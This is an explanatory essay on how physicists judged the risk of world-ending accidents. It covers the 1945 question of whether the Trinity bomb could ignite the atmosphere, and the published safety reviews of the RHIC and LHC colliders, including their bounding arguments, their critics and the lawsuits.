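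Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. Compton recalled in his memoir that they thought experiments would be needed to confirm that the air could not ignite (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). By Bethe's account, his calculation quickly convinced Teller, and convinced Oppenheimer when he got back.

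The theorists returned to the question after Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. Teller, who had raised it, gave it to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Konopinski had written his thesis at the University of Michigan under George Uhlenbeck, although Wiescher and Langanke call him Teller's graduate student. Before the war he had held a fellowship under Bethe, whose answer he was now checking. The three men were probably among the best-qualified people in the world for this work, but they weren't independent of one another.

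When the first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the test code-named Trinity, no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

### The report that came a year too late

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Popular accounts often name a document that cleared the test, and HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) names this one, saying that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings in it six months before Trinity. By August 1946 the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, so nobody needed a calculation to know that a bomb of that size would not ignite the atmosphere. The report was mainly useful for judging the much larger bombs that Teller wanted to build.

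In July 1945 the physicists relied on earlier work than the calculation people usually discuss, and much less is known about that work. Bethe's 1942 estimate is known from his recollections. He also remembered that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers", but gave no dates. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but historians know it only from a reference to a document numbered LA-001. That number is doubtful, because LA-1 is the *Los Alamos Primer*, the notes of Robert Serber's introductory lectures for new staff.

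The laboratory's records include one result of the early work. The Los Alamos theorists found that at a temperature of 3 million electron volts (MeV), or about 35 billion degrees, air would lose energy about 60 times too fast for the reaction to keep going. This was far hotter than any bomb they were planning. They had assumed that only the most energetic fusion reaction would occur, and that it would occur as often as theory allowed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made much the same assumptions in 1946, so their report is probably a fair guide to the earlier reasoning, though it can't show how carefully anyone had checked that reasoning before the test.

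### Energy gained against energy lost

The ignition report compares two rates. Fusion in hot air releases energy, most of which goes first to the nuclei. The nuclei pass some of it on to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes and can't help to keep the air hot. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the *safety factor*:

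safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the safety factor is above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out. If it is below 1, the reaction could sustain itself and might spread.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate the energy losses fairly well, but the energy gains depended on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. They therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They concentrated on nitrogen because the other main nuclei in air are much more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways, and they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 MeV, the yield of the reaction that makes magnesium and helium. They also assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. One version of the calculation ignored the electric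 repulsion that normally keeps slow nuclei apart, and another included it. They assumed at first that the products of each fusion deposit all their energy where they form, which would do the most to sustain the reaction.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers hydrogen. The air normally contains little of it, but an explosion over the ocean could introduce more by raising clouds of steam. The paper concludes that reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen could not add significantly to the danger.

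This is a *bounding argument*, meaning one that concludes a harm is impossible, or rarer than a stated rate, whatever the unknown details turn out to be. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't need to know how often nitrogen fuses, as long as it fuses no more often than they assumed.

At low temperatures the safety factor is enormous, because the nuclei repel each other and hardly ever fuse. As the air gets hotter, fusion increases much faster than radiation does, partly because the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei. Near 10 MeV, more than 100 billion degrees, the safety factor is only about 1.6. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this drop the "only disquieting feature" of its results. If nitrogen fused more than 60% faster than the paper assumed, there would be no safety margin left.

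### Why a bomb could not heat enough air

The figure of 1.6 applies to a temperature that no bomb could have produced in enough air, so the real margin of safety was larger. The helium nuclei from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they stop. In a much smaller hot region, most would escape and take their energy with them. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would therefore have to heat a ball of air with a radius of about 57 metres.

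Heating that much air to 10 MeV would require the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium if all the energy went into the air. The authors thought at most 1% of it would, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb released as much energy as the complete fission of slightly more than one kilogram, so it was too small by a factor of roughly 100 million.

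This second argument is much stronger than the first. It depends on how much energy fission releases and how much air a sphere contains. Physicists knew both well in 1945, and an error of 60% or even 1,000% would make no practical difference. Bethe could therefore be confident without any measurements of nitrogen fusion. A bomb heats air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke, and at those temperatures nitrogen nuclei seldom get close enough to fuse.

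Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. But the figure of 1.6 did not include another energy loss. In a large volume of hot air, light collides with fast electrons and carries off some of their energy before it escapes. They expected this to stop any reaction once it had spread a few hundred metres.

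The report ends less confidently than this reasoning would suggest. It concedes that the air might conceivably sustain "some other less simple mode of burning", and the calculation could not put a bound on processes nobody had thought of. It adds that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment. The abstract is also inconsistent, calling a chain reaction in air unlikely in its first sentence and impossible in its last.

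### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, not from any of these calculations. Buck described a conversation with Compton, who told her that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", so the project continued.

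Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the original figure. He also says Compton approved the Trinity test based on those odds, whereas Buck wrote about continuing the project. In July 1945, Oppenheimer, not Compton, ran the bomb laboratory, and he reported to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project.

Even in its original form, the figure is hard to believe as the result of a calculation. The ignition report contains no probabilities, and its method doesn't produce any. The method compares energy gained with energy lost to determine whether the reaction can sustain itself. To get a probability, the theorists would have had to judge how likely their argument was to be wrong, and there is no sign that they tried. It would also be quite a coincidence for the result to come out just below the highest risk that Compton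 would accept.

Bethe said that Compton went on worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's. That is plausible, although Bethe was describing another man's state of mind decades later. Buck may also have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have misremembered a conversation from 17 years earlier. The figure is decent evidence that one of the project's leaders believed the work should stop at some level of risk, but poor evidence of how large anyone thought the risk was. Max Tegmark has since named his "Compton constant", a probability of losing control of AI, after the story.

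### What the other witnesses remembered

Bethe always dismissed the idea of atmospheric ignition in public. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, and added that in Oppenheimer's place he wouldn't have bothered to go to Michigan. In 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". At the Trinity test he worried that the bomb might fail to explode, because he had helped design the device that started the chain reaction.

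Bethe's testimony carries a lot of weight because he understood fusion better than almost anyone and did the first calculation himself. But he was also defending the work of the division he had led, and by 1991 he had been answering alarmed questions about it for years. He also misdated Compton's interview, placing it in 1947 or 1948. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comment appears with Horgan's article, suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much effort and concern there had been in 1945. Wellerstein credits Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who wrote *The Doomsday Machine*, with showing that people at the time could not dismiss the idea so easily, though he doesn't accept Ellsberg's whole argument.

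The earliest statement is in a letter Teller wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the test, about the objections people might raise to a hydrogen bomb. He said there was not "the remotest possibility" that it would ignite the atmosphere. In his opinion the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists' conclusions depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller seems to admit here that Trinity was less certain than Bethe remembered, though he was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison with a weapon that had already worked. He also said only that the earlier risk was greater, so he may have thought both risks were extremely small.

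James Conant, a chemist, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior scientific administrators, watched the test. He expected a quick flash, but a white light seemed to fill the sky for seconds. He immediately thought that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". Fermi had been taking bets on it. People who seriously expected the world to end would hardly have joked about collecting their winnings, so the betting supports Bethe. Conant's moment of terror shows that he remembered the question, and perhaps that he had never followed the answer, but it is little evidence about the physics.

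### Bridgman's warning and the later proofs

In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised an objection that an outside reviewer might have raised before Trinity. The United States was preparing to explode a bomb under water at Bikini Atoll, and Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether it might ignite the ocean. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument because he thought nobody had the imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked extremely weak.

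Bridgman worried mainly that the public would find out how casually scientists had dealt with the question and turn against science altogether, though he didn't really expect the world to end. His letter reached Groves in March 1946. The underwater test went ahead in July, and the ignition report followed three weeks later. The timing suggests that Bridgman may have prompted the report, but no one has shown that he did.

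In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked Gregory Breit and a group of physicists to redo the analysis from first principles. They improved the method and came to essentially the same conclusion, according to Wellerstein. Around the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could at last measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The nuclei fused less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so their overestimate had been on the safe side. For security reasons, Alexander Zucker and the other young physicists who took the measurements were not told their purpose directly.

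The public argument began in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb might still ignite the air or the oceans, citing the three-in-a-million figure from Buck's article. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told the Department of Energy much the same in a classified letter.

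Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the fullest treatment in 1979. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* they worked out what it would take for a nuclear explosion to travel through an atmosphere or an ocean indefinitely. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could do this "under any circumstances". An ocean would need about twenty times as much deuterium as the real ones contain, as well as an explosion of about 20 million megatons to start it, which is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb anyone has ever set off. (Wellerstein's comment gives 200 million megatons, apparently through a slip in converting units.)

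Weaver and Wood had measurements that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller lacked in 1946, and they asked what conditions any such explosion would need instead of testing whether one particular reaction would burn. Their proof shows that Trinity could not have ignited the atmosphere. But it appeared 34 years after the test, so it can't show that the people who went ahead in 1945 had good enough grounds.

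### Who knew, and who decided

Everyone who considered the risk of atmospheric ignition before the test worked on the bomb. The theorists at Berkeley knew about it from the start, Oppenheimer took it to Compton, and Conant knew it had come up. Compton and Conant were civilians, but they were helping to run the project and could not speak for the public. Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the danger with the civilian authorities above them. If they never did, neither Franklin Roosevelt, who approved the project, nor Harry Truman, who was president at the time of the test, had the chance to ask how sure the physicists were.

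No one seems to have formally decided that the risk was acceptable. Compton apparently thought in 1942 that he could stop the work, and according to Buck's article he set the limit on acceptable risk himself. Once the theorists had satisfied themselves and Oppenheimer, the work continued. Groves and the government he served had the authority to hold the test, but it was a handful of physicists who judged that it wouldn't destroy the world.

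Adolf Hitler may have heard more about the danger of a runaway reaction than either American president. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction would certainly stay under control, and not getting a final answer. Their concern was that fission would spread, whereas Teller's was that nitrogen would fuse. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the Earth might turn into a glowing star. But Speer published this long after the war, when he had good reason to make his own role look better. Germany had largely given up on a bomb by 1942 for practical reasons, and little evidence suggests that this fear was decisive.

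### Careful physics and a closed review

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) credits the physicists with taking Teller's question seriously when other teams might have ignored it, but he criticises the conditions in which they answered it. Secrecy ruled out external review, so a calculation on which the world might depend got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which gave them a motive to conclude that it was safe. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the calculation had been checked enough. He isn't convinced that they managed the risk successfully, partly because Los Alamos badly miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb in 1954.

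Others do not consider the episode reckless. In their view, Teller raised a worry, the theorists resolved it by calculation, and by 1945 no gamble remained. The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* praises the physicists for taking such care during a war, when they believed they were racing Germany. It accepts that Ord may be right that nobody should ever bet the fate of the world, but still presents their standard of care as admirable.

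The defenders are right about the physics. The bomb was too weak to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of about 100 million, and no plausible error in the rate of nitrogen fusion could have made up the difference. Zhao's version, in which the scientists thought they might burn up the atmosphere and detonated the bomb anyway, is unfair to them. If they had stopped work every time somebody imagined a catastrophe, even one that had been thoroughly refuted, they could not have done any new physics.

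But Ord's complaint doesn't depend on the physics being wrong. In July 1945, nobody outside the project could have known the argument was good, because they couldn't have known it existed. Even Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics who ran one of the project's main laboratories, apparently never saw the calculations. If Bethe was right about that, the review failed to reassure one of the few people who had both the standing to ask for reassurance and the training to understand it.

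Wartime secrecy kept the physicists from publishing, but they could still have sought a second opinion. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a separate team of its own scientists to analyse the problem from scratch, and another to make the best possible case against going ahead. This would have been feasible even in wartime. In the spring of 1943 Groves appointed a committee of scientists and engineers to review the whole research programme at Los Alamos, so he could evidently find qualified people whom he trusted with the secret. One member, John Van Vleck, had been at Berkeley when Teller asked his question. Breit's group did the kind of independent recalculation Ord describes, but not until 1951, six years after the first test.

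## The safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider

Half a century after the Trinity test, physicists building particle colliders faced a similar question, and they could answer it in public. They published their safety arguments before starting the machines, and several outsiders attacked those arguments.

A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and crashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. The most powerful is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around deep beneath the border between France and Switzerland. It belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. A collision between two of its protons releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other, but concentrates it in a space far smaller than an atom.

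### A letter to a magazine

The public argument over collider safety began in 1999 with a different machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start. RHIC collides gold nuclei, and a reader named Walter Wagner asked *Scientific American* whether it might create a black hole, an object so dense that nothing can escape its gravity. The magazine printed his letter with a reply by Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek dismissed that possibility but mentioned, apparently as an afterthought, that the collider might make "strangelets", lumps of an unknown form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but reporters were soon asking whether RHIC was safe, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*.

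Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to assess the risk: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself. They finished their report in September 1999, within about three months of the letter, and a physics journal published a revised version the next year. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay the start. Three theorists at CERN reached the same conclusion in a separate paper. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that CERN might have gained from a delay at its American rival, which makes the CERN theorists' verdict look more honest. But CERN was also planning heavy-ion collisions, which would have raised the same fear.

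### What people were afraid of

The Brookhaven review considered three disasters, and CERN's later reviews added a fourth.

A *microscopic black hole* would be far smaller than an atom. If it lasted and the Earth's gravity trapped it, it might absorb one particle after another until it had consumed the planet.

A *strangelet* would contain many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. The known particles with strange quarks decay within about a nanosecond, but some theorists have speculated that a larger lump could be more stable than ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract the positively charged nuclei around it and turn them into more strange matter. In the worst case, it would reduce the Earth to a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

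*Vacuum decay* would be worse. Physicists think that empty space may have several possible states, much as water can be liquid or solid. If ours is not the state with the lowest energy, a violent enough event might tip a small bubble of space into a lower one. The bubble would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, in principle the whole universe.

A *magnetic monopole* would be a particle with only one magnetic pole, north or south. Nobody has found one. In some theories monopoles can break up protons, so one might destroy nuclei as it travelled through the Earth. The monopoles in those theories are tens of billions of times too heavy for the LHC to produce, but CERN's reviewers also considered lighter ones.

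Black holes were the easiest risk to dismiss at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force. Johnson writes that in their original report they called an accelerator powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

This assurance lasted about two years. In 2001 two pairs of theorists, one of which included Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested that the LHC might make black holes after all, perhaps one per second. They were exploring the idea that space has extra dimensions too small to notice. If it does, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances than Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. The Brookhaven physicists had calculated correctly from the accepted theory of gravity, but other physicists had found a credible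 reason to doubt that theory.

### CERN's first review, and its reliance on Hawking

CERN's director-general responded by appointing a panel of six physicists, the LHC Safety Study Group, which reported in 2003. CERN called the panel independent, although one of the six worked there. The panel accepted that the LHC would produce black holes if the new theories were right, but argued that the black holes would vanish almost at once.

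In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, now called Hawking radiation. Smaller black holes are hotter and evaporate faster. One made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, which is too short to absorb any matter.

Almost all physicists believe that black holes evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had done much to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". When opponents of the LHC cited the paper, Unruh told *The New York Times* that they had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. In the summary of a 2007 talk, he had already called the effect "almost certainly right". That level of confidence is enough for most purposes in physics, but it is uncomfortable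 in a safety case for the whole planet.

### CERN's second review

In 2007, with the LHC nearly complete and journalists and the public asking more questions, CERN's management set up a second group. Four of its members, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked in CERN's theory division. The fifth, Igor Tkachev, had also been there but gave his affiliation as the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found "no basis for any conceivable threat". On black holes, it drew heavily on a much longer paper that Mangano had written with Giddings.

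CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory's governing council, received both documents in May 2008. Five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, reviewed them for the committee. CERN then made the documents public, a few months before it planned to start the machine. *Physical Review D* also published the paper by Giddings and Mangano after peer review.

Ellis and colleagues still expected any black hole to decay before it reached the walls of the detector, so Johnson isn't quite right that CERN had by now abandoned the argument from evaporation. They also gave a second reason to expect decay: if colliding quarks can make a black hole, then under quantum mechanics the black hole can turn back into quarks. But they no longer relied on decay alone. They also used astronomy to examine what would happen if all this theory were wrong and the black holes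 were stable.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles, mostly protons, that arrive from space at enormous speeds. The most energetic carry far more energy than any accelerator can supply. When cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, they cause collisions much like those at the LHC, and such collisions have happened for as long as the Earth has existed.

To compare the two, one has to allow for the fact that a cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still. Most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and only a small part is available to make new particles. For a proton with energy *E* that strikes a stationary proton with rest energy *m*, the available energy is about

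√(2 × *E* × *m*).

The LHC was designed to collide protons of 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) head-on, which makes all 14 TeV available to create new particles. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs about 100,000 TeV to match that.

About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such cosmic rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth's surface per second, so one hits a given square metre only once in several decades. But about 250,000 hit the whole Earth every second, and more than 3 × 10²² have hit it since it formed. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's two main detectors to record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions each over their planned lifetimes. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme on the Earth about 100,000 times. On the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, they have done so about a billion times. For all the stars in the visible universe, Ellis and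 colleagues estimated a total of 10³¹ LHC programmes so far, with another 30 trillion every second.

If these collisions could cause a catastrophe, the Earth, the Sun and a great many other stars should have gone long ago. The argument is attractive because nobody needs to know what the collisions produce. It is a bounding argument, like the one in the ignition report, but it rests on a record of natural trials where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had only a calculation. (People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, which complicates the evidence from the Earth itself.)

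The argument is strongest against vacuum decay. A bubble of new vacuum would expand regardless of the speed of the particles that started it, so it doesn't matter whether the collision happens in a tunnel or in deep space. Piet Hut and Martin Rees worked this out in 1983. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had already occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ planned for RHIC.

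It also deals with monopoles. If the LHC could make them, cosmic rays would have made them too, and the Earth would have stopped them because they interact so strongly with ordinary matter. The planet should therefore already contain plenty of them. The 2003 panel had calculated that a monopole able to destroy protons would destroy only a microgram of matter before it left the Earth.

### The Moon and the furnace

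The cosmic-ray argument is harder to apply to strangelets, because the feared collisions are between heavy nuclei and most cosmic rays are single protons. Jaffe and colleagues based their argument on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has iron on its surface. Some cosmic rays are iron nuclei. They estimated that fast iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

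But RHIC collides gold, which is much heavier than iron, and a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the lunar surface so fast that it might break up before doing any damage. The CERN theorists had avoided the second problem by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space, some of which would produce a strangelet slow enough for a new star to absorb. The star would then explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to happen often. That argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, listed several such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), and in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* he criticised how both teams had handled the probabilities. Jaffe and colleagues revised their paper in response.

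Kent himself said that his loopholes did not affect the theoretical case, and Jaffe and colleagues came to base their conclusion mainly on that case. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last, a collision to be able to make one, and the stable form to be negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues had separate reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

By 2008, RHIC had also provided eight years of evidence. Its collisions behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet should fall apart at a small fraction of that temperature, so Ellis and colleagues compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would contain less of the surplus matter that a strangelet needs, so, unusually, the more powerful machine was the safer one. The first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the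 LHC would be enough for an initial test of the furnace model, so physicists could check this assumption of their safety case almost as soon as the machine was running.

### The gap in the argument

A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving forward at nearly the speed of light. A black hole made this way in the atmosphere could cross the whole Earth in about a twentieth of a second and escape into space. At the LHC, the two protons have equal and opposite momentum, so a black hole might come out slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays would then be no evidence that the LHC is safe, because any black holes the rays made would have escaped.

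Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, first asked which black holes made by cosmic rays would escape the Earth and the Sun. Most would start with an electric charge because they form from charged quarks, and matter slows charged particles in well-understood ways. The Earth would stop a singly charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop a charged black hole of any mass the LHC could produce. Both bodies have survived, so charged black holes are harmless.

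A neutral black hole is harder to rule out. Only gravity would act on it, so it might hit only one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. Such a black hole would be dangerous only if it lost its charge by a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation but did not emit Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens, but they assumed it and worked out the consequences.

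### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Giddings and Mangano first calculated how quickly a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth. It would begin so small that solid rock would be almost entirely empty space to it, and it could grow only by running into particles. Its growth rate would depend on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the radius of an atom), the black hole would still be harmless when the Sun dies. If the distance is greater, the black hole could endanger the Earth sooner. Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano put the minimum time at 300,000 years in the worst case.

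They then looked for objects dense enough to stop a neutral black hole at cosmic-ray speeds. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs a comparable mass into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. If cosmic rays can make stable black holes, they have been making them in these stars for a very long time, and the stars would have stopped the black holes. With so much matter around it, a black hole would grow quickly and destroy its star. Giddings and Mangano found that if gravity is unusually strong out to more than about 15 ångströms, these black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know have survived for a billion years or more.

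| Distance over which gravity is unusually strong | Why a stable black hole would not threaten the Earth |
|---|---|
| Less than 15 ångströms | It would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies |
| 15 to 200 ångströms | It would grow too slowly, and old white dwarfs show that it does not exist |
| More than 200 ångströms | Old white dwarfs show that it does not exist |

The two halves of the argument overlap by a factor of more than ten, so a moderate error in either would not leave a gap between them. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they also chose assumptions that made the danger look greater. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. Despite growing evidence to the contrary, they also assumed that most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes than protons of the same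 energy.

The white dwarfs are the most delicate part of the case. Many have strong magnetic fields, which drain energy from incoming cosmic rays, so only massive white dwarfs with weak fields are suitable. Johnson counts eight of these in the paper, and the data for five of them come from a single publication. But even one old white dwarf would be very strong evidence if it had stopped roughly as many black holes as the calculation predicts. Neutron stars provide some additional evidence. Their magnetic fields are even stronger, but cosmic rays can hit a companion star and send black holes into the neutron star, and neutrinos, which have no charge, can reach it directly.

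The result applies to the LHC but not to every later collider. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis at that energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (2016). They reported that they could exclude stable charged black holes.

### What the outside critics found

Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, calculated that a black hole from the LHC might destroy the Earth a little more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. CERN did not answer him formally but arranged for Hermann Nicolai, the director of a German institute for gravitational physics, to comment on the argument. Nicolai found it invalid and inconsistent.

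Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government, was a more serious critic. In August 2008, seven weeks after CERN released its documents, he posted a paper that praised Giddings and Mangano's work but argued that some risk remained. He argued that under a different model of black holes, proposed by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, a black hole might release as much energy every second as a large nuclear explosion without having the same effect on a white dwarf. He also objected that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size for the black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf. He asked CERN to raise the machine's energy step by step rather than abandon it.

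Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently. Casadio and Harms later argued, with a colleague, that their model did not imply a catastrophe at the LHC, which badly weakens Plaga's first objection. Giddings and Mangano did not mention his second, and Johnson had found no answer to it from CERN by late 2009. There may well be a good answer. But reviewers who want the public's trust should address every objection from a competent critic, even one they think is weak.

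### The objection that the reviewers were insiders

Johnson asks what people would think if a drug company sold a medicine based on a safety review by its own employees. CERN's 2008 safety report had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. One of the five, Mangano, also co-wrote the paper on which the report relied, and his co-author, Giddings, had already accepted a visiting position at CERN. Johnson says three of the four reviewers of Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, were experimenters who planned to use it, but this seems to be an overcount because two of the four, Jaffe and Wilczek, are theorists.

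The reviewers had reasons to want a favourable answer. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and the cancellation ended many careers. Mangano told a conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who examined the Brookhaven debate in 2000, thought many of his colleagues were "more concerned with the public relations impact" of what people said than with complete objectivity. He thanked several physicists for their help without naming them, to avoid associating them with his views.

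CERN replied that people outside the laboratory had checked the work. The Scientific Policy Committee consists of scientists from other institutions, and the American Physical Society's particle physics division and Britain's Institute of Physics both endorsed the conclusions. A panel of complete outsiders might also have had little to contribute. Ellis doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

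That reply answers the narrow complaint that CERN assessed the safety of its own collider. It does not fully answer the broader one, because nearly everyone who could check the paper belonged to a profession that wanted the LHC to run. It also didn't help that Ellis called the critics "nuts" in a talk to CERN staff and that the physicist Brian Cox used a cruder word.

The wording of the conclusions became firmer as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee said that the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger. Johnson is right to find this suspicious, because nobody had discovered anything new between these statements. But he goes too far when he accuses the committee of inventing the evidence from the Sun, which Giddings and Mangano use to argue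 against a danger from charged black holes.

None of this changes the evidence from the ages of white dwarfs. A biased author can still make a sound argument, and because CERN published this one, Plaga could check it for mistakes without anyone's permission. But he had to do so as a private individual. CERN paid several physicists to show that the LHC was safe, and there is no sign that it paid anyone to try to show the opposite.

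### The lawsuits

Opponents also went to court in at least four places. In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped to fund the LHC. They argued that American law required an environmental impact statement before the collider started up. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the American contribution was too small to bring the project under that law. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought the plaintiffs should take it up with politicians. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

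In Germany, a plaintiff sued to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. The case reached the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused to take it up in 2010 because the plaintiff had not coherently explained how the LHC would cause a disaster. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order in August 2008, in a short email that gave no reasons. A Swiss court dismissed another case because CERN's treaty with Switzerland protects it from lawsuits there. No court heard expert witnesses on whether the LHC was dangerous.

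Johnson thinks the usual legal tools wouldn't work for a judge who did reach that question. American courts can halt an activity before trial if the plaintiff raises serious questions and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge may have only days to decide whether a paper that most physicists can't follow raises serious questions.

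Expert witnesses would not help much. Judges are supposed to ask whether an expert's theory is testable and whether other scientists generally accept it. The critics' theory could be confirmed only by the disaster they fear. General acceptance is of little use to a judge when the plaintiffs claim that the whole profession has misjudged a risk it wants to take.

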